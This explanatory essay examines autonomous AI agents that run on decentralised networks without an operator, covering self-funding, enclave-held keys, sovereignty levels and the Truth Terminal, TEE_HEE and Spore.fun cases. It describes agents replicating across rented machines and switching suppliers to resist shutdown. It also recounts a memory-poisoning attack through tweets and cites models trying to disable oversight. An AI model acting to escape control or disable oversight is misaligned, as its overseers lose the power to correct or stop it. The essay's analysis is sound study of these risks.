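# The ethics of autonomous AI agents on decentralised networks without a central operator

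## What is an AI agent without an operator?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools. It might book a flight, rewrite a company's code or trade a currency. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change it or shut it down. The principal is the person or group it acts for. If a travel company runs a booking agent for its customers, the company is the operator and each customer is a principal. Someone who runs an agent on a home laptop for their own use is both.

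Since 2024 some developers have built agents that hold their own money and run on decentralised networks, in which many independent parties run computers under shared rules and nobody owns the whole network. In the most ambitious designs, nobody, including its developers, can alter the agent, empty its wallet or turn it off once it has started. This is difficult for ethics and law because most ideas about controlling AI assume that it has an operator. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, find that assumption in the EU's AI Act, in the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and in the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

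### The technology underneath

A blockchain is a record of which many computers keep identical copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) compares it to a public bulletin board where people can post messages but never remove them. The computers, called nodes, follow a procedure for agreeing on the order of the messages, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. A well-functioning blockchain also accepts any valid message fairly promptly, even if some nodes try to block it. Most of the networks relevant here are permissionless, meaning open to anyone without approval.

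A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run exactly as written by the network's nodes. It lets strangers make a deal without a trusted middleman. Often even its author cannot change or withdraw it once it is on the blockchain. Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that halting one rogue contract in 2016 took a disputed change to the rules of the entire Ethereum network.

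Money on a blockchain is held in a wallet, which is controlled by a secret number called a private key. The network accepts a transfer if it is signed with the right key, regardless of who or what signed it. An agent can hold a key, but it cannot easily open its own bank account because banks require a customer with a name and a passport.

The agent cannot keep that key on the blockchain itself, where everything is visible by default. A large language model cannot practically run there either, since every node would have to repeat every calculation. The usual solution is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Most phones contain one to guard fingerprint or face data. An enclave can also produce a signed statement of which program is running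 inside it, so people elsewhere can check that it is the software they expect. Enclaves used to be too limited for AI work, but Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported them since 2024. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for a small language model and close to zero for a larger one.

The agent still needs a machine to run on. On markets such as Akash and io.net, anyone can offer or rent processors, and software matches the two sides. Phala is a similar network that supplies machines with enclaves. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) uses the term "permissionless compute" for computing that anyone, including a smart contract, can buy without an account or a company's consent.

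Tokens are tradable units issued on a blockchain. Projects sell them to raise money, and some give their holders votes. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that uses smart contracts to hold money and to vote. Members who own more tokens usually get more votes. A DAO can be an agent's principal and can also hold the right to update the agent's software.

### One agent through a full cycle

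Suppose an AI agent sells market analysis. A company would ordinarily run it, but its builder could instead put it in a secure enclave on rented decentralised hardware and have no further involvement, leaving it without an operator.

Ordinarily, a customer's payment goes into the company's bank account, where the company can spend it and a court can freeze it. In the decentralised case, it goes into a wallet whose key the agent generated inside the enclave. As Hu and Fangting describe it, the intended result is that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the key or sign in the agent's place. Many agents take payment in stablecoins, though, and the companies that issue these tokens and keep them at the value of a dollar or another currency can freeze them.

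Next come the bills. The company would normally pay these, and could stop paying. The decentralised agent pays from its own wallet, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the condition for this to last:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + H + F + W$$

The left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right side is the total cost over the same period: using the model ($M$), using outside tools ($T$), renting computing and storage ($H$), paying transaction fees ($F$), and redoing failed work ($W$). An agent that meets the condition needs no sponsor, while one that doesn't will run down its savings and stop. Hu and Fangting point out that this is bankruptcy rather than death, because anyone can restart the agent by sending its wallet more money. Restarting it presumably also requires a surviving copy of its software and memory. So no one person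 can end the agent by cutting its budget, but its customers could if they all stopped buying, as could its suppliers if they refused to sell.

Then the agent chooses what to do. The surrounding software sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns a proposed action, and the software turns the proposal into a transaction. An ordinary operator has most control at this stage, because it can rewrite the instructions, read the logs or require a person to approve each step. If the model belongs to another company, that company can also halt the agent at once by banning the account or withdrawing the model. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, call this a kill switch.

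Outsiders cannot read or edit instructions sealed in an enclave unless the builder left a way to install updates, which many builders would want. A developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed had built an agent that runs entirely in an enclave, with email and Twitter accounts that the developer could not access. The developer also described a key-management system in which one key, several keys together or a DAO vote could authorise changes. If one key is enough, whoever holds it is still the operator.

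The software now signs the transaction. On a company's own system, the company controls the key and can revoke it. Here the enclave makes the signature, and the machine's owner should be unable to forge or alter it. The owner can still unplug the machine, because an enclave protects secrecy and correctness but can't keep the machine running. To survive being unplugged, the agent needs a second copy on someone else's hardware, with access to the same key or to other funds.

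Finally, the network executes the transaction. The nodes check the signature, apply the rules and add the result to the blockchain. A bank or payment company might have blocked or reversed the transaction, but undoing it on a blockchain would take something like the network-wide rule change of 2016.

### Autonomy and sovereignty

An agent can do all of this without supervision and still have an off switch, so Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy from sovereignty. An autonomous agent perceives, decides and acts without continuous human oversight, but some higher power may be able to take control of it. A sovereign agent manages its own resources and behaviour in a setting where no higher power can override it, meaning that people have no way to pause, change or stop it while it is running. Most commercial agents are autonomous to some degree, but almost none are sovereign.

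Hu and Rong (2026) add in *Sovereign Agents* that the immunity comes from the infrastructure. Sovereignty therefore depends little on how capable the agent is. A crude trading program in the right enclave could be harder to stop than the most capable model in a company's data centre.

Sovereignty is also different from disobedience. The essay *On the Loose*, from September 2026, discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It describes the agents involved as rogue but not sovereign, because they did not try to copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or obtain replacement computing. A sovereign agent might for years do exactly what its builder hoped, and the worry is what happens if it stops.

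In practice there are degrees. Qu and colleagues set out four levels, and the people who can stop the agent differ at each:

- At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and can end the agent by closing the program or revoking its credentials.
- At level 2 the agent covers its own costs but lives on one host. The hosting company can shut it down however much money it has.
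- At level 3 it can rent new machines and copy itself to them. It persists as long as new copies appear faster than people take old ones down, so stopping it takes several parties acting together.
- At level 4 it can also rewrite its own strategies and code when platforms change their defences.

Qu and colleagues reserve the term "fully self-sovereign" for level 4, and wrote in April 2026 that no such agent yet existed. Their definition requires only that shutdown by any single actor be "practically difficult", a weaker condition than nobody being able to shut the agent down. Hu and Fangting define the term differently. Their sovereign agent may still have an owner who sets its goal and collects the profit, and it becomes self-sovereign when it is its own principal. In the strict sense, a self-sovereign agent controls its own keys and pays its own costs, and nobody can override it. Much of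 this vocabulary comes from a small group of researchers. Botao Amber Hu is an author of four of the papers discussed here, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that the categories are right.

### Hu and Rong's six layers

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (May 2026) gives the most detailed account of where control over an agent can lie. It divides an AI system into six layers, each of which can range from fully centralised to fully decentralised.

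| Layer | Centralised example | Decentralised example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini, which customers reach only through the company's service | Altered copies of Llama or Qwen that people pass around on Hugging Face |
| Training | A computing cluster at Google or Meta | INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on machines that volunteers around the world could join |
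| Computing | Amazon's cloud | Enclaves rented through Phala |
| Software around the model | ChatGPT, where OpenAI sets the tools and safeguards | Modified versions of open-source agent software such as OpenClaw or ElizaOS |
| Identity | A corporate account with a named, verified person behind it | An agent with no traceable person behind it |
| Ownership | One user or company that can modify the agent or shut it down | An agent with its own wallet and no override for anyone |

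Many cases fall between these two ends. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of their open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, for anyone to download, and cannot recall them. A person can adjust such a model on a single consumer graphics card without any cloud company knowing. On the ownership layer, a DAO or a wallet that needs several people's signatures divides the power to override the agent among many people but does not remove it. Hu and Rong also track how agents are funded, from a corporate budget at one end to the agent's own income at the other.

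The fourth layer, which engineers call the harness, includes the standing instructions, the memory, the list of permitted tools and the safeguards. Hu and Rong regard it as the main determinant of how an agent behaves once deployed. Training a new model is expensive, whereas reconfiguring a harness takes hours, so thousands of agents can use the same model and behave quite differently.

### Does partial decentralisation add up?

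Hu and Rong's central claim is that control can fail even if no single layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation across several layers compounds into a system that no single point of intervention can govern. They then ask who could answer for such a system and whether punishing anyone would stop it. Their reasoning depends on the parts being interchangeable. If a cloud company comes under pressure to remove an agent, someone can move it to a home computer or to rented decentralised hardware. They say it is enough that this option exists and is getting cheaper, even if not every agent uses it.

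A running AI agent needs a model, a machine and money at the same time, so anyone who can withhold one of them can stop it. If a single company supplies one of the three, it can stop the agent even when the other two are decentralised. The claim that no one controls such an agent therefore seems wrong if taken literally.

Automaton is an open-source template for self-funding agents. Its project page advertises an AI that can earn its existence and replicate "without needing a human". According to the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, the software monitors its wallet balance, economises when funds run low and stops at zero, which is a real cycle of earning and spending. But BestHub's *Web 4.0* describes the agent renting servers and calling models such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5 through Conway, a platform the same team built, and paying in the stablecoin USDC. An Automaton agent set up this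 way has its own key, but at least three outside parties could interrupt it: Conway, the model provider and the stablecoin issuer.

Whether they could do so in practice depends on more than their place in the chain. The supplier must be able to identify the agent among its customers. If requests to Claude arrive through an account belonging to Conway, Anthropic might have to cut off every Conway customer to stop one of them. The supplier must also be willing to act, and the agent must be unable to find a substitute in time. Hu and Rong's argument is stronger on this last point. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* notes that Venice.ai already sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without accounts. An agent whose software can switch to such a service would keep running after a ban by OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps with a weaker model. Venice.ai is itself a company and could close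 or change its terms, but without accounts it would struggle to single out one buyer.

The claim holds for an agent that can replace any supplier faster than the supplier can cut it off, but not for one that depends on a single hosted model or platform, regardless of how many decentralised layers either agent uses.

The hardware is harder to replace, because every enclave comes from one of a few chip makers and sits in somebody's building. In autumn 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat the enclaves in common server chips. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, an attacker with physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment can extract the keys used to sign an enclave's statements and forge new statements in as little as 15 minutes. The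 researchers used a forged statement to join the test version of one enclave-based network and obtain its shared secret. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that such an attack exposes encrypted data while a program is running. It announces no fix, because AMD never designed its enclaves to resist physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position.

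The owner of the machine an agent runs on may therefore be able to do more than unplug it. An owner who could read the agent's wallet key could take its money. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, which protects the agent from burglars but leaves it dependent on the cloud company. The Ritual engineer adds that a network can be permissionless without being decentralised, because anybody may be free to add a machine even if every machine is rented from Google in the United States. Allen and colleagues add that one also has to trust the chip makers, since the design does not prevent a manufacturer from secretly helping a government to pass off a fake enclave as a real one.

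None of this gives the public much power to override an agent. Someone has to find the right machine first, and a host that steals an agent's key does not make the agent accountable to anyone. But it does affect how to read claims about existing systems. Hu and Rong write that the original deployers of Spore.fun, a project whose agents cover their own costs and create new agents, cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or stop them. A month earlier, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. These claims can both be true, because the deployers may have given up their own override while a host, a chip maker or another supplier kept one.

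## Which such agents exist, and how independent are they?

Thousands of AI agents with their own wallets and tokens have appeared since 2024, and Hu and colleagues cite a combined market value of $10 billion in December 2024. Few of these agents seem to have run without an operator for long, and the best-known ones had more human help than many descriptions suggest.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. Its creator, the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey, had been running conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude. In one of about 9,000 such conversations, according to the online magazine Pirate Wires, two copies made up a religion based on an obscene image from the early web. Ayrey built Truth Terminal by further training an open-weight Llama model through conversations with a modified Claude, using only about 500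 megabytes of data, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. In a conversation that the Daily Dot quoted in October 2024, its plans after the grant included getting more computing power, launching a token, planting forests and writing fart jokes. That month, its holdings of a new token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), passed $1 million in value. The token's total market value later peaked at about $1 billion.

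Accounts differ on who created GOAT. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued it. But Hu and colleagues, including Rong, attribute it to fans, and CIP attributes it to cryptocurrency traders responding to the bot's posts. Fans or traders are the more likely creators, since that also fits Ayrey's account of people making "meme coins" around the bot's ideas.

Ayrey says Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts. In the CIP interview he also describes choosing among branches of text the model generated and steering towards the novel ones. Both can be true, because the model may write every word while a person decides which version continues. The Daily Dot reported that Ayrey had the log-ins for the X account, had deleted two posts and was watching the bot in real time to reinforce its learning. He said he did not post to the account himself.

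Ayrey also controlled the bot's money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, a cryptocurrency news item, quotes him as saying that he managed its wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, a "trust or similar", designed to meet the bot's needs. He said he would leave its tokens alone until a transparent governance process was in place. Trustees own a trust's property and manage it for a stated beneficiary or purpose, so the plan would have moved control from Ayrey to trustees, not to the software.

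According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation manages the wallet and the intellectual property, and provides legal and technical support. Ayrey presented it as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. In the meantime, he and a financial committee were discussing how to handle the assets.

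Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its account and wallet independently, but Ayrey's own statements are better evidence, since he held both and had little to gain from playing down the bot's independence. Even when its tokens were worth more than a million dollars, Truth Terminal was still at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' four-level scale, where a human sponsor supplies the accounts.

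### TEE_HEE

As long as a person has the password to an agent's account, outsiders must take that person's word that the model wrote a post. The AI developer Nous Research raised this problem, citing Truth Terminal as an agent that could not prove its autonomy, and built an agent called TEE_HEE to solve it. TEE_HEE posted on X and could send and receive ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. An enclave held its main account credentials and its wallet key so that only the agent could use them.

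*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a "timed-release recovery window" in TEE_HEE's design, which kept developers from acting as the agent during the run but let people recover the credentials afterwards. So TEE_HEE came closer than Truth Terminal to having no operator, but only for a fixed period.

Even during that period, the enclave ensured only that nobody could log in and type a post, if it worked as intended. The builders had chosen the model and written its instructions before sealing them in, and X could still have suspended the account.

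### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, the network that supplies enclaves, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent had to raise money, pay for its own computing and produce successors, or shut down. Under the project's rules, only an AI could create another AI.

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. In the life cycle they describe, an agent first launched a memecoin, a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention. The agent advertised the token on X and used the proceeds to rent an enclave from Phala. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child with its own wallet and token. The child inherited its parent's settings with random changes,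 such as how often it posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

This system worked as designed. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped running. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million.

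The agents could therefore post, issue tokens, pay rent and reproduce without a person carrying out each step. But they could not deal on their own with "snipers", traders and bots that watched the parents' wallets and bought up each new token the moment it appeared. This left little for other buyers, and the new agent lost the market it needed. After snipers ruined the first round of launches, the developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair to them. A second patch launched candidates at random, dropped any with suspicious early trading and announced the address only once the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong call these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need such protection are really evolving "in the wild".

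People shaped the offspring too. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to the next generation, Adam's account posted against such human involvement and Eve's posted in favour of it. The two agents had identical code but different stored conversations. Hu and Rong attribute the split to those conversations and to chance, not to any conscious decision. Tong turned the two posts into policy. Adam's descendants would get no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept human proposals, cap individual contributions and pay a share of their profits to their parent.

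Hu and Rong report that the developers also kept a kill switch that let them terminate any agent at will. Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict this. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, also by Hu and Rong, says that the original deployers cannot stop the agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as evidence that agents already operate with no human able to stop them. Unless the developers removed the switch after the 2025 study, both claims are wrong. The agents also rented their enclaves from a network that the same team had built, and X could cut them off from their audience. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from anyone who uses its developer tools.

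If money from token buyers counts as revenue, the surviving agent had probably reached Qu and colleagues' level 2, at which an agent covers its own costs but a host can still shut it down. Spore.fun also had some features of level 3, because its agents could set up new agents. But each child had to find its own buyers and was not a spare copy of its parent, and none of the children lasted.

### The wider market

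Researchers picked these three projects because they were unusual. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied a more ordinary group, agents that invest through decentralised finance (DeFi), which means trading and lending by smart contract. They started with about 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects, of which 1,035 fitted their definition of an investment agent. They examined 10 in detail, chosen for size and variety, so the results are not estimates for the whole market.

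Only three of the 10 agents (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively traded pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits between interest-earning schemes, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. An identifiable team or a DAO operated each one.

Four of the projects had public wallets, but even for these, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had initiated the trades, because the signature looks the same either way. Hu and colleagues describe Eliza, originally named ai16z after the venture capital firm a16z, as the first AI venture capital fund fully managed by an agent. Its software can trade only if the developer adds an optional component. Outsiders cannot inspect which components a particular agent has, so the public record neither confirms nor refutes the description.

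Yu and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind the two main toolkits for building such agents. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on the Virtuals Protocol platform by September 2025, but its team said that most were basic connections to other services and few could carry out advanced trades. Both teams had a commercial reason to say the opposite, so these admissions deserve some weight, though they concern the models of 2025.

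The study's best-known figures are about the people who bought the agents' tokens. Across 11 projects on Solana and 925,323 wallets, holders had made at least $2.4 billion on paper at the peak. By the end of February 2026, they had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% of *profitable* wallets (2,590 of 259,016, or about 0.3% of all wallets in the study) took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. These numbers imply total gains of roughly $2.2 billion and total losses of roughly $2.4 billion, so the redistribution from some holders to others was much larger than the net loss.

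The net loss is also very uneven across projects. In the table below, the median is the result for the middle-ranked wallet. The approximate totals are each project's average result multiplied by its number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Median result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$3.93 | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
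| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | about −$166 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$21.05 to $0 | about −$54 million |

Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about 1% of the wallets but most of the net loss, and one wallet there shows a loss of $56.7 million. The owner of that wallet may not have paid for the tokens. Yu and colleagues could not distinguish purchases from gifts or transfers, so they worked from daily balances and treated every increase as a purchase at that day's price. An insider who received free tokens near the peak and kept them would appear to have lost a large sum. The $191.7 million figure is therefore uncertain. The finding that 62% of wallets lost money is less sensitive to a few extreme cases, and the typical loss was small.

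These losses are a poor measure of how well the agents traded. The agents' treasuries gained $34.3 million, mostly unrealised, while token holders lost money. A token usually gave its owner no claim on the treasury, and its price could be far out of proportion to the assets the agent managed. Axelrod's token reached a peak valuation of $22.7 million, but the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244. Agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their highs, compared with a 54% fall for Solana's own currency during the study period.

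All three researchers have ties to the industry. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Yu is also at Stanford. Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company, and belongs to IC3, an academic blockchain research group. Because their employers benefit if the sector does well, their unflattering findings are more credible, but there is more reason for caution about their interpretation that the market is immature and the underlying model is not inherently flawed. Their data mainly cover October 2024 to November 2025, a single boom and bust, which is too little to show whether the problems come from an immature market or a flawed model.

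### Covering the costs

An agent that nobody sponsors needs an income, and token sales during a boom are not a dependable one. Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite give a sense of how hard it is to break even. One AI agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. A different system, MiniMax's M2.5 model, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, which is $168 for a full week. If a single agent had that income and that model cost, then in the notation of the break-even condition:

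$$\mathbb{E}[R] - M = 200 - 168 = 32$$

That leaves $32 a week for tools, hosting, fees and failed attempts. At $1.20 an hour, the model alone would cost more than the agent earned.

The calculation assumes that the model runs day and night. If the same posts took 40 hours to write, the model would cost $40 and leave $160. An agent can often save money by doing nothing, although it still pays for hosting and storage. The income is just as uncertain, because it comes from one good week and depended on a publishing platform that could change its terms or stop paying for machine-written posts.

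Freelance work pays more per job, but in 2025 agents were bad at it. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, including game development, 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for leading agents such as Manus. At that rate, an agent would complete one project in 40. Even if clients tolerated the failures, the average attempt would have to cost less than a fortieth of the fee for the agent to make a profit, which is less than $5 for a $200 project.

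Agents have improved a great deal since that score was recorded, and the amount an agent can spend on each attempt without losing money rises quickly with its success rate. An agent that completed half of its projects could spend $100 on each attempt at a $200 job and break even. A higher score on the Index would still not show that an agent could support itself, because the score doesn't include the cost of each attempt. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark that measured revenue and running costs together, and they saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods.

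A profitable agent might not keep its profits. Qu and colleagues describe designs in which an agent and its copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect these designs to appear before fully independent ones because developers make money from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can also stop the copies by withdrawing the funds.

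An agent can also run at a loss for a long time if it has enough savings. Spore.fun's original agent had $114,072 in May 2025. At $168 a week, that would pay for a model like M2.5 for about 13 years, excluding hosting and other costs, if the wallet kept its value. The money came from people speculating on a token, so the agent could keep running for years after they lost interest.

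## Why would anyone give up control of an agent, and should they?

A builder who gives up every override can no longer fix the agent's mistakes, and may never see its profits. Supporters think giving up control can still be worthwhile because an operator is also a risk. Someone who can correct an agent can often also take its money, change its rules or shut it down under pressure.

### The case for removing the operator

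Suppose 5,000 people deposit money with a trading agent. If a company runs the agent and holds its private key, an employee with access can take the deposits. Keeping the key only inside an enclave prevents this. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so no insider can suddenly sell everything.

An operator can also cheat without stealing, for example by secretly telling the agent to promote a friend's token. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the post that introduced TEE_HEE, points out that a promise to forget the password doesn't help, because nobody can check that a person has forgotten something.

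TEE_HEE's builders therefore published its code and had the enclave take over the X account by changing the password. The enclave then signed a statement containing the account's name and a fingerprint of the software running inside it. Anyone could build the published code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the statement. If the two matched, the published program controlled the account, and the builders could not replace it without being detected.

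Removing the operator also makes an agent harder to censor. Qu and colleagues argue that many of the risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which can suspend its accounts, limit its access or change their policies. An agent that can move elsewhere is less exposed to these risks, so its builder may earn more by giving up control. There are political reasons too. EigenCloud, which offers enclave hosting, lists a whistleblower platform on which an agent in an enclave turns anonymous tips into news reports. The hope is that nobody could force such an agent to drop a story, as a newspaper's owner can, or to name a source, as a court can order an editor to do.

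Finally, a community could share an agent as a common resource, which Hu and colleagues call "intelligence as commons". Such an agent could hand out a DAO's grants, moderate its discussions or run characters in a shared game. The creator of a blockchain social app told the researchers that an agent can keep carrying out a policy as people come and go, without anyone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. DeepGov, a project that uses configurable "AI politicians" to help allocate funding, publishes the politicians' settings so anyone can rerun a decision and trace every edit to the rules.

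These arguments call for different designs. Preventing theft requires that no insider can spend the money, while preventing secret changes requires only that every change be visible. A community that shares an agent will probably want to be able to change it, and DeepGov is designed to keep people "at the steering wheel". Only the argument about censorship requires that nobody can stop the agent, because a government could force anyone with an off switch to use it.

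Some supporters want agents to be independent for the agents' own sake. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents would be "genuine economic peers to humans", and Nous Research's post ends with a playful declaration of their freedom. This would be a serious moral reason to give up control if agents had interests of their own, but Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that today's models are self-conscious.

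### What the builders said

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS.

Eleven of the 13 interviewees built, managed or invested in such projects, and the other two were researchers. Hu and colleagues found them by emailing known developers and asking for further contacts, which they acknowledge tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. They did not recruit customers, token buyers or people harmed by an agent. The study is therefore good evidence of why people build these agents, but weak evidence that anyone else benefits.

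Interviewees' main motive was distrust of companies and fund managers, and some thought machines were more honest. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," said a developer at a decentralised cloud provider. This is doubtful, since *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly pushed them towards a goal. The model running inside an enclave might therefore cheat, even though the enclave keeps out people who might.

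The interviewees disagreed about what they were building. Several described an agent that nobody can edit and that needs no human help after launch. A manager at a decentralised finance company objected that the agents themselves aren't really decentralised, because the models and the logic connecting them do not run on a blockchain, and because the agents mostly deal with people on centralised platforms.

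During the Spore.fun experiment, attackers flooded an agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The agent read the posts and stored them in its memory, so the attackers didn't need to break into its enclave. On a blockchain social app, agents published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Hu and colleagues report that builders had not fully foreseen many of the problems they met. The builder of a sealed agent has to get it right before launch because, unlike an ordinary software company, they can't release a flawed first version and repair it later.

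Perhaps for this reason, many interviewees still wanted some form of oversight. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, and another suggested a group that could jointly freeze an agent. Others expected to stop agents by cutting off their access to data or models. According to one developer, Spore.fun's kill switch stopped an agent if the market value of the agent's token fell for two weeks. That rule would not stop a harmful agent whose token was rising.

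### Correct execution, wrong decision

Hu and colleagues call the central problem a "trustless-versus-trustworthy" paradox. Trustless technology lets people rely on a program without relying on whoever runs it. This works well for a simple smart contract. If a contract is written to pay Alice $100 on 1 June, proof that it ran unaltered is also proof that it followed the agreement. An AI agent's code is closer to an instruction to pay whomever a model chooses, so proof that it ran unaltered doesn't show that the model chose the right person.

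Suppose a sealed agent pays out grants for a DAO whose recipients include Riverside Clinic and Riverside School. The members write, "Riverside has filed its report, so please send the second half of its grant." They mean the clinic, but the agent sends $20,000 to the school. Every technical check succeeds despite the mistake. The enclave's statement is genuine, the signature is valid and the network accepts the payment.

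An operator could pay the clinic from reserves, ask the school for a refund and correct the agent's instructions before the next payment. Without an operator, the members can still find the mistake easily, because the payment is public. They can also send the agent a clearer request and ask the school for a refund. But nobody can edit the agent's memory, so if it records that the agent has already paid Riverside, the agent may make the same kind of mistake next month.

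An enclave can prevent some errors by enforcing rules that the model cannot break. *Using TEEs for Social* (2024) describes how Azuki, a digital-art project, let a fan post from the Twitter account of one of its characters. The permission from Twitter set no limit on the number of posts, but the enclave allowed one at most. Similarly, a $5,000 cap on each payment in the grant agent's code would have reduced the loss. A list of approved recipients would not have helped, because the school was on it. Telling the two Riversides apart takes judgement, which the DAO had used a language model to provide.

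Sealing an agent also changes whom its followers have to trust. To believe that TEE_HEE was independent, followers had to trust Intel, whose key authenticated the enclave, and whoever had checked the published code. They also had to trust OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models, because TEE_HEE's model ran outside the enclave. Nous Research acknowledges that it relied on OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. If OpenRouter had returned altered text, the agent would have posted it, and the enclave's statement would still have passed verification.

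One way to narrow this gap is SVIP, a method described in *AI Identity* (2026) that aims to prove that a particular model produced a particular output. But that output can still be wrong. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people should always keep some control. Their reasoning has five steps:

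1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each increase moves control from people to the system. At the lowest of five levels, a program merely displays a model's output. Higher up, the model chooses between set paths, then selects tools and then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top it writes and runs new code.
2. The underlying language models are inaccurate and inconsistent, and over many steps one error leads to others.
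3. Risks to people therefore grow with autonomy. Safety is the greatest concern, because actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and people cannot write safeguards for processes that the agent has yet to invent.
4. An agent that can freely write and run code could override human control. At lower levels developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties.
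5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and partly autonomous systems offer a better balance.

A false alarm in 1980 illustrates the value of human checks. American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and discovered the error.

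"Fully autonomous" here means able to write and run code without preset limits, whether or not the agent has an operator. Qu and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run). Anthropic could have stopped those agents at any time. The grant agent might have a single payment tool and write no code, which would put it below Mitchell and colleagues' top level even though nobody could stop it.

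So their conclusion doesn't strictly cover every sealed agent, but much of their reasoning does. The grant agent can make a chain of errors, and it lacks what they most want to preserve, people's ability to say "no". Adewumi and colleagues also oppose full autonomy but define it in a third way, as an agent developing its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agents keep the goals their developers gave them, so they might not meet that definition either.

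There is good evidence that errors accumulate. It is plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They used product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to reason about 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy can also bring more benefits for some of these values, including efficiency. The last step of their argument is the easiest to dispute, because the 14 values do not include protection from the operator, the benefit that mattered most to the builders Hu and colleagues interviewed.

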